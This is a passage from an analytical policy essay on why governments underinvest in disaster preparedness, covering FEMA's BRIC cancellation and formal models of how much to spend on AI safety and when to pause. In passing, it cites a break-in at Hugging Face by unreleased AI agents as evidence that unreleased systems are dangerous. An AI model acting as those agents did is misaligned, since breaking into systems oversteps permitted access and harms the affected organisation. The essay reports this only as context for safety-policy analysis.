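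The studies can all be right. Healy and Malhotra measured election results, when few voters may have known what the government had spent on preparedness. Gilens and colleagues told people exactly what the governor had done, so their result shows what voters might reward if they knew about it.

### Comparing the explanations

Voters' lack of attention to preparedness could explain both sets of findings. Television crews film helicopters rescuing people from roofs, but seldom film a levee that holds. Healy and Malhotra could not test this explanation directly because they had no data on news coverage. They found no sign that voters rewarded even the largest projects, but they point to Project Impact, a FEMA programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000, when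 they held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. A brief from the 2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, describes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise preparedness, so voters never learn about it and the legislator's belief goes uncorrected.

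Attention can also fade before construction is finished. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, with completion due in 1978. It moved the date to 1991 and later to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters named flood protection as their main concern. The two surveys asked different questions, which accounts for some of the drop.

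Short terms of office are a common explanation, but these data support it less. If the problem were only that voters don't credit politicians for projects that outlast their terms, projects finished within one presidential term should have won votes, but they did not. Success is still hard to see within a term. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, 96 percent of four-year terms will pass without one, and the government's spending on preparedness will look wasted. This problem could be smaller for AI. In the numerical example, where the warning comes two years ahead on average, a real danger would strike within four years of the warning 86 percent of the time.

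*The problem of prevention*, a theoretical paper, argues that years of good luck may also lead people to underestimate a risk they do not understand well. It adds that elected officials have the most reason to neglect disasters that are relatively unlikely. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters did not support preparedness more than anyone else. People who thought a disaster likely in their own county did not support it more either, once other differences were taken into account, but patient people did. An AI incident that frightens the public might therefore do little to build support for safety capacity unless somebody also explains what the capacity would achieve.

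Local governments may expect a higher level of government to rescue them. Before the 2004 election, the federal government paid 59 cents in relief for every dollar of disaster damage, up from 11 cents before the 1988 election. If a county could count on 59 cents, a project that cost it $1 and prevented $2 of damage would save it only 82 cents, so it might hold back. Healy and Malhotra did not test whether counties reason this way. A small country might similarly leave AI testing to the United States or Britain.

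In Gailmard and Patty (2019), *Preventing Prevention*, voters are rational and still discourage prevention. They know that incumbents spend too little on it, but they can't see why a particular politician wants to spend more. As a simplified example, suppose 20 percent of politicians are self-serving and always propose a prevention project, because it lets them reward their friends. The others propose one only when it is needed, which is half the time. Voters who see a proposal but can't judge the need should raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is self-serving from 20 to 33 percent. An honest politician who wants to be re-elected may therefore not propose a project that is needed.

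The model explains why voters don't reward preparedness at elections, but it fits the survey evidence less well. Gilens and colleagues found that people with little trust in government still preferred prevention, and that the risk of corruption was not among the more persuasive reasons for favouring relief. Distrust may be a bigger obstacle for AI safety, because few voters could judge whether a £100 million laboratory was worth building.

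Governments do not always underinvest in preparedness. The American government spent heavily on airport security after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and passengers see that security every time they fly. Britain founded its institute for testing AI before any AI disaster had occurred.

### The cancellation of BRIC

A government that has started to prepare may stop. FEMA launched its Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme during Donald Trump's first term to reduce the cost of future disasters. In April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, cancelled it as "wasteful and ineffective", according to FEDagent's *FEMA Restarts BRIC Disaster Grant Program after Federal Court Order*. The decision halted about 2,000 projects, as the National Association of Counties reported in *Counties regroup after FEMA’s resiliency grant program resumes* (2026).

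A group of states sued that July, and in August a federal court barred the government from spending the money on anything else (Oregon Department of Justice, *FEMA Disaster Mitigation Grants*). In December the judge, Richard Stearns, ordered FEMA to restore $3.6 billion (Associated Press, *Judge orders Trump to restore FEMA disaster mitigation funds*, 2025). Three months later, Stearns found that FEMA had kept the money available but had still not carried out parts of the ruling (*Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*, 2026). FEMA invited applications for up to $1 billion in late March 2026, nearly a year after the cancellation (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit*, 2026).

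The programme had also been slow in other ways. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reported GAO's findings that project reviews took seven to nine months and that FEMA made no awards for 11 months. Congress had provided $4.8 billion, of which FEMA had awarded $2.5 billion and paid out $62 million. Some of the gap between awards and payments is normal, because FEMA reimburses communities for work they have already done.

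The restart did not undo the damage. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that by June 2026 communities were scaling back projects they had planned for years. *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in November large protective projects in the region, including flood and earthquake defences, were still waiting for FEMA's approval.

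FEMA has defended the new version of BRIC, saying it has less bureaucracy and focuses on major infrastructure. NOTUS, a news outlet, reported that the cancellation disproportionately affected counties that voted for Trump in 2024. That fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that presidents favour their supporters when giving relief but not when funding preparedness. If the administration had expected to lose many votes by halting these projects, it would probably have spared more of them.

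### When a government might ignore the warning

In the numerical example, the first stage was worth 9.9 because the government always paid for the rest of the capacity when a real warning left it enough time. Let x be the probability that it does so. The first stage is then worth:

−2 + 0.3 × 0.779 × 51 × x = 11.9x − 2

Building everything now is still worth 8, because it needs no further vote. The first stage is better only if x is above about 0.84.

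| Chance of acting on the warning, x | First stage now | Wait | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 3.35 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 8 |

When x is below about 0.17, paying for the first stage is worse than doing nothing, because the government will probably never finish building the capacity.

Nobody has measured x for AI. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that it is low after an ordinary disaster. It can be much higher after a spectacular one, even one that happens elsewhere. In January 2005, California's experts called the flood risk in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". In 2006, after Katrina, the state's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64 percent in favour. By early December, almost five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, it had not led to any safety project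 with a lead time of years. A government would need good reasons to put its own x above 0.84.

Someone who distrusts future governments therefore has a reason to build everything now. But the reasons for that distrust also make the money harder to get now, because today's politicians face the same voters as future ones, and asking for 10 before any warning is harder than asking for 2. Suppose x is 0.5, so that the first stage is worth 4 and the whole capacity is worth 8. Asking for the whole capacity is then better only if the government is more than half as likely to approve it as to approve the first stage. If the chance of approval is 80% for the first stage and 20% for the whole capacity, asking for the first stage is worth 3.2 and asking for everything is worth 1.6.

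A later government may also close finished capacity, just as FEMA halted projects that were under way. If there is a 10 percent chance of closure before the danger arrives, building everything now is worth 0.9 × 18 − 10, or 6.2. The first stage is then better whenever x exceeds about 0.69, provided that the first stage is not closed too.

### Making action more likely

Money that a legislature sets aside for several years is harder to withdraw than a yearly budget. BRIC's history partly supports this. Because Congress had provided the money for a specific purpose, the states had grounds to sue and the court could stop it from being spent elsewhere. The court could not keep the work going, though, and Judge Stearns acknowledged that layoffs and a budget freeze had contributed to the slow restart, according to FEDagent. A fund for AI safety capacity would need to protect staff posts and contracts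 as well as cash, since a laboratory that loses its specialists for a year may not get them back.

Voters can also commit money themselves. Besides California's flood measure, Gilens and colleagues list $800 million for flood protection in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey. Campaigners often time such votes to follow a disaster, so the results may overstate what voters would approve in a year without one.

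An automatic trigger would release money after a specified event without a new vote. FEMA's Hazard Mitigation Grant Program worked partly this way, reserving some preparedness money for areas with recent damage. Healy and Malhotra nonetheless found no significant link between damage and total preparedness spending, so the rule's effect was either small or obscured by spending on other programmes. The rule also released money only after the damage, which would be too late for a catastrophe. A trigger for AI would have to respond to an earlier event, such as a test result, and pay for the second stage from money already in the fund. In the numerical example, raising x from 0.5 to 0.9 would add 4.8 to the value of the first stage, more than twice what that stage costs.

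An independent body that checked whether projects were needed would help most if Gailmard and Patty are right about voters' suspicions. In the simplified example, if such a body blocked three-quarters of the unnecessary projects and none of the necessary ones, voters who saw an approved project would put the chance that its sponsor was self-serving at 24 percent instead of 33. None of these studies tested such a body, but Bechtel and Mannino's experiment suggests that information about effectiveness shifts people's views somewhat, and about equally in both parties.

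Politicians could also tell voters what they are paying for. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties, and politicians explain the losses it would prevent (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026). A test institute may find it easier to explain its value than levee builders do, because it can publish the faults it finds in each new AI model, while most people learn what a levee is worth only during a flood.

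## Models of how much to spend on AI safety and when

The numerical example has a single capacity with a fixed price, so it can show when to build but not how much to spend in total. Several models address how much money, computing power or time a society should give up for safety, whereas the adoption models address how quickly it should start using AI.

### How much money to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled charitable funders who want artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well. Each year the funders choose how much of their capital to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. The rest earns interest, but it becomes useless once AGI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be. The funders maximise:

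∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

- p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t.
- Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. It follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as research and influence accumulate.
- d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The next table gives the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a rough percentage of capital per year. Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

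| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 2040 | 18 | 12 | 6–8 |
| 2050 | 15 | 10 | 5–9 |

Funders were spending at most 3 percent. If safety is hard and AGI is far off, they should spend slowly, because they start on the flat part of the S-curve and need to save enough to reach the steep part.

These figures date from October 2022. More than half of the wider pool of wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt the next month. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When Cook and Corlouer instead drew most of the inputs from wide ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year.

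Funders should generally spend faster if they expect AGI sooner. Suppose they know the arrival date and earn no interest. Because each extra dollar in a given year achieves less than the one before, they should spread their money evenly over the years that remain. With eight years left, as in the 2030 case, they should spend 12.5 percent of their starting capital each year, and with two years left, 50 percent. The table's rates for the 2030 case are higher than 12.5 percent partly because AGI might arrive before its median date. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would therefore justify spending faster than any case in the table. Ord's median is 12 years away, which puts it between the 2030 and 2040 cases, which were 8 and 18 years away in 2022.

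If safety is so hard that no amount of spending could make much difference by an early date, however, funders may do better to save in case AGI arrives late. Cook and Corlouer found this only occasionally.

Their assumptions also make hurrying very expensive. Each year's research progress is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending increases progress by only 23 percent. To do the same research in half the time, funders would have to spend ten times as much each year, or five times as much in total. In the earlier illustration of Dierickx and Cool's argument, the total cost only doubled.

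Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm" to their model, which would give funders six months' exact notice of AGI's arrival. When funders could spend a tenth of their money in those six months, the alarm raised the value of the objective by 36 percent. It also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected. One likely reason is their assumption that earlier research makes work after the alarm more productive.

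### How much of national income to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks the same question for a whole country. A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of T years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person maximises:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

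Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, V is the value of the life that follows if all goes well, and β discounts it to today. At the best level of spending, the last dollar must do as much good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives a rule for s, the share of income to spend on safety:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(c × u′(c))

- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
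- δ is the risk that remains.
- The last factor is the value of a life divided by consumption.

Jones suggests at least 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for the last factor. The 180 comes from dividing about $10 million, the value American agencies place on a life, by the $56,000 the average American consumes in a year. The product of the three is 1.8 percent.

In the full model, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent of income every year. Changing one assumption at a time gives answers from 5.9 percent, if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also cared about one future generation. In 10 million simulations with random inputs, the best share averaged 8.1 percent, though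 it was zero in a third of them.

These shares look far too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth 0.4 years' income, a quarter of its cost. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of life in years of income but safety spending in ten-year periods.

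With matching units, the rough rule gives 0.18 percent instead of 1.8. In the full model, the first dollar spent would bring only about 42 cents of benefit, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. Spending would become worthwhile once the risk exceeded about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 and 10 percent. The best share of income to spend would be 8.3 percent at the lower risk and 15.8 percent at the higher one. Jones kept the headline result, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year in most scenarios, in the abstract of the published chapter. The calculation supports that result for risks of several percent, but not for the baseline risk of 1 percent.

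Even 0.18 percent of British national income would be about £5 billion a year, roughly 80 times the AI Security Institute's budget. But nobody knows the value of η, and a government can't work it out from the formula.

### How much time safety research needs

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, focuses on a similar unknown, the productivity of safety research. A regulator must set rules for a leading AI company before learning how productive that research is. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the hazard, which is the chance per month of losing control of AI for good. It also wants to promise a deadline, so that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late and a rival has no time to overtake.

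The company divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. It starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and finishes with AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The hazard is:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

- F is how capable the AI is.
- h(F) is the danger of having such a system at all, which adds up month by month.
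- k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger system, however fast the company takes it.
- S is accumulated safety knowledge.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's hazard h would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and it would need at least 17.2 months to comply. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

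One policy that can keep them is to learn first. The company spends 12 months on safety alone, then develops its AI along the original path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development takes an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest available for safety.

| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year customer services lost |
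|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% at that productivity, 2% at the assumed level | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then serve some customers | 100% of the assumed level | 8% | 4.1% |

The second policy would feel more expensive at the time than it looks over five years, because customers would get nothing for the first two and a half years.

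These results depend on judgments about the future. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that a system of independent safety assessments would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce that reduction, a month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The 8 percent risk in the table is not evidence that safety research works, because the calculation assumes that it does.

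A lower starting risk would not change the productivity thresholds, because Gan would lower the ceiling in proportion. Evidence that safety research is much less productive than assumed would change the answer completely. If it were half as productive as assumed, the regulator would have to give up one of the promises.

### Whether to pause early or late

Gan also works out what an extra month of safety research is worth at each point. Suppose the company stops development for a month and then carries on as before. In the simplest case, the month reduces the total hazard by roughly:

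m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the hazard of keeping the current system for another month. At the start, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. (A total hazard of 1.386 corresponds to a 75 percent risk.) It falls as development proceeds and turns negative after about 16 months. By then the current system is itself dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

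A later pause can be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings become obsolete. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
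|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where it gains just three points. A ceiling on the hazard can push the pause later still. With the last row's assumptions and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. The company would not learn enough in 12 months if the pause started earlier, and the hazard would already have exceeded the ceiling if it started later.

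In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) favours a late pause. He looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected lives. They have 40 years left on average, but might have 1,400 if superintelligence worked and cured ageing. On those figures, launching at once is better than never launching if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

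Delay helps if safety work reduces that chance faster than people die of other causes. If the initial risk is p₀ and it falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) ]

where m₀ is 1/40, the yearly death rate now, and m₁ is 1/1,400, the rate afterwards. For an initial risk of 20 percent, the formula gives:

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
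| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

If safety work progresses very slowly, waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile, and if it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom then assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have the finished system to study, and slows down again after a year or so. Under this assumption, the best plan is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

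Bostrom's conclusion depends on whose lives count. He leaves out future generations, though he showed in 2003 that counting them could justify very long delays. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development into secret or military projects, and declines to draw policy recommendations from the models.

Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about how dangerous a powerful system is before its developer releases it. In most of Bostrom's models, keeping such a system in the laboratory adds no danger, so the only harm from a late pause is that people die of other causes in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, the last few months are the most dangerous time to pause. The break-in at Hugging Face by unreleased agents somewhat supports Gan's assumption.

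### Whose computing power to use

More computing power for safety research means less for something else. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines whether to take that computing power from serving customers or from capability research. In the paper's model, a regulator minimises the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose.

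Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also delays the end of development, when those computers could serve customers. If customers would then receive more than 63.5 percent of all computing power, they would lose so much from the delay that the computing power for extra safety research should come from them instead. If they would receive less, some should also come from capability research. In Gan's main case customers would receive 95 percent, so it should all come from them.

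Which source is cheaper depends on how companies now use their computing power. Gan assumes that half goes to capability research, which becomes the cheaper source above about 64 percent. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power serves something other than paying customers, which points to capability research as the cheaper source.

If customers give up about two months' worth of services, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. That sacrifice is about 0.4 percent of five-year services, compared with 13 percent for the learn-first policy, but it leaves a far higher risk than that policy does. Safety research should also get more of its computing power early, relative to customers, because early findings protect against more of the later hazard. This could reverse if safety research became more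 than about three times as productive by the end.

### The models compared

| Model | Choice | Objective | Unknown quantity | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer | Share of capital to spend each year | Highest chance that AGI goes well | When AGI arrives | 5–35% a year, against at most 3% in 2022 |
| Jones | Share of national income to spend | Highest welfare of people now alive | Size of the risk and effect of spending | 5.9–29.5% a year as published; nothing in the baseline with matching units |
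| Gan, on ceilings | Computing power for safety, and when to use it | Keep limits on both hazard and delay | Productivity of safety research | Learning first leaves 8% risk and costs 13% of five-year services |
| Gan, on computing power | Who gives up computing power, and when | Lowest risk for a given loss of services | How safety research works | Risk falls from 75% to 51% for about two months' services |
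| Bostrom | Launch date and length of pause | Longest and best lives for people now alive | Risk at launch | Develop quickly, then pause for months or a few years |

The percentages are not comparable with one another, since they refer to charitable capital, national income, customer services and the risk of catastrophe.

### What the models leave out

None of the models includes the time it takes to build an institution. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money adds to research in the year funders spend it. In Jones's model, a dollar spent in the last year before the danger reduces the risk as much as a dollar spent in the first. The company in Gan's model can move all its computing power to safety overnight and has enough researchers to use it.

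Leaving out lead times makes late spending look too useful. In the simplified version of Cook and Corlouer's model, if AGI is eight years away and anything funders pay for takes three years to work, all the useful spending must happen in the first five years, at 20 percent a year instead of 12.5. In Gan's scenario, if the company needed six months to recruit staff and prepare tests, it would have 24 months left instead of 30. Safety research would then have to be at least 72 percent as productive as assumed, up from 57 percent. But lead times can be a reason to spend less if projects would finish only after AGI arrives.

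The models also assume that whoever makes the plan carries it out, which favours plans that depend on a later decision. In the last row of Gan's table of pauses, starting a pause in month 9.2 reduces the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for starting at once. If the chance that the government will really order the later pause is below 94 percent, it should order one now. Rivals may also leave the government no time for either pause, and Gan's fixed deadline represents them only roughly.

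Political failure can raise or lower the value of spending today. Each pound does more good now if later governments are likely to spend too little, because returns to spending diminish, but less good if they are likely to abandon unfinished projects.

Finally, none of the models lets a government pay for a cheap first stage and then decide whether to build the rest. Bostrom comes closest, with a version in which developers test a finished system repeatedly and launch it sooner if it passes. Models without stages undervalue small early projects that would show whether larger ones are worthwhile. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who must allow for productivity as low as 69 percent of the assumed level has to take 13 percent of five-year services from customers. If research showed in advance that productivity was at least the assumed level, the regulator would have to take only 4.1 percent. That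 research could therefore be worth almost 9 percent of five-year services, but the model doesn't include it as an option.

A short pause in AI development would be more useful to a government that has already paid for the first stage. In the numerical example, suppose AI companies respond to the warning by pausing for six months, which delays the harm by the same amount. A government that has done nothing still needs three years to build its capacity, so the pause raises the value of waiting only from 3.35 to 4.3. A government that has paid for the first stage can finish within the pause, and the value of that stage rises from 9.9 to 13.3.
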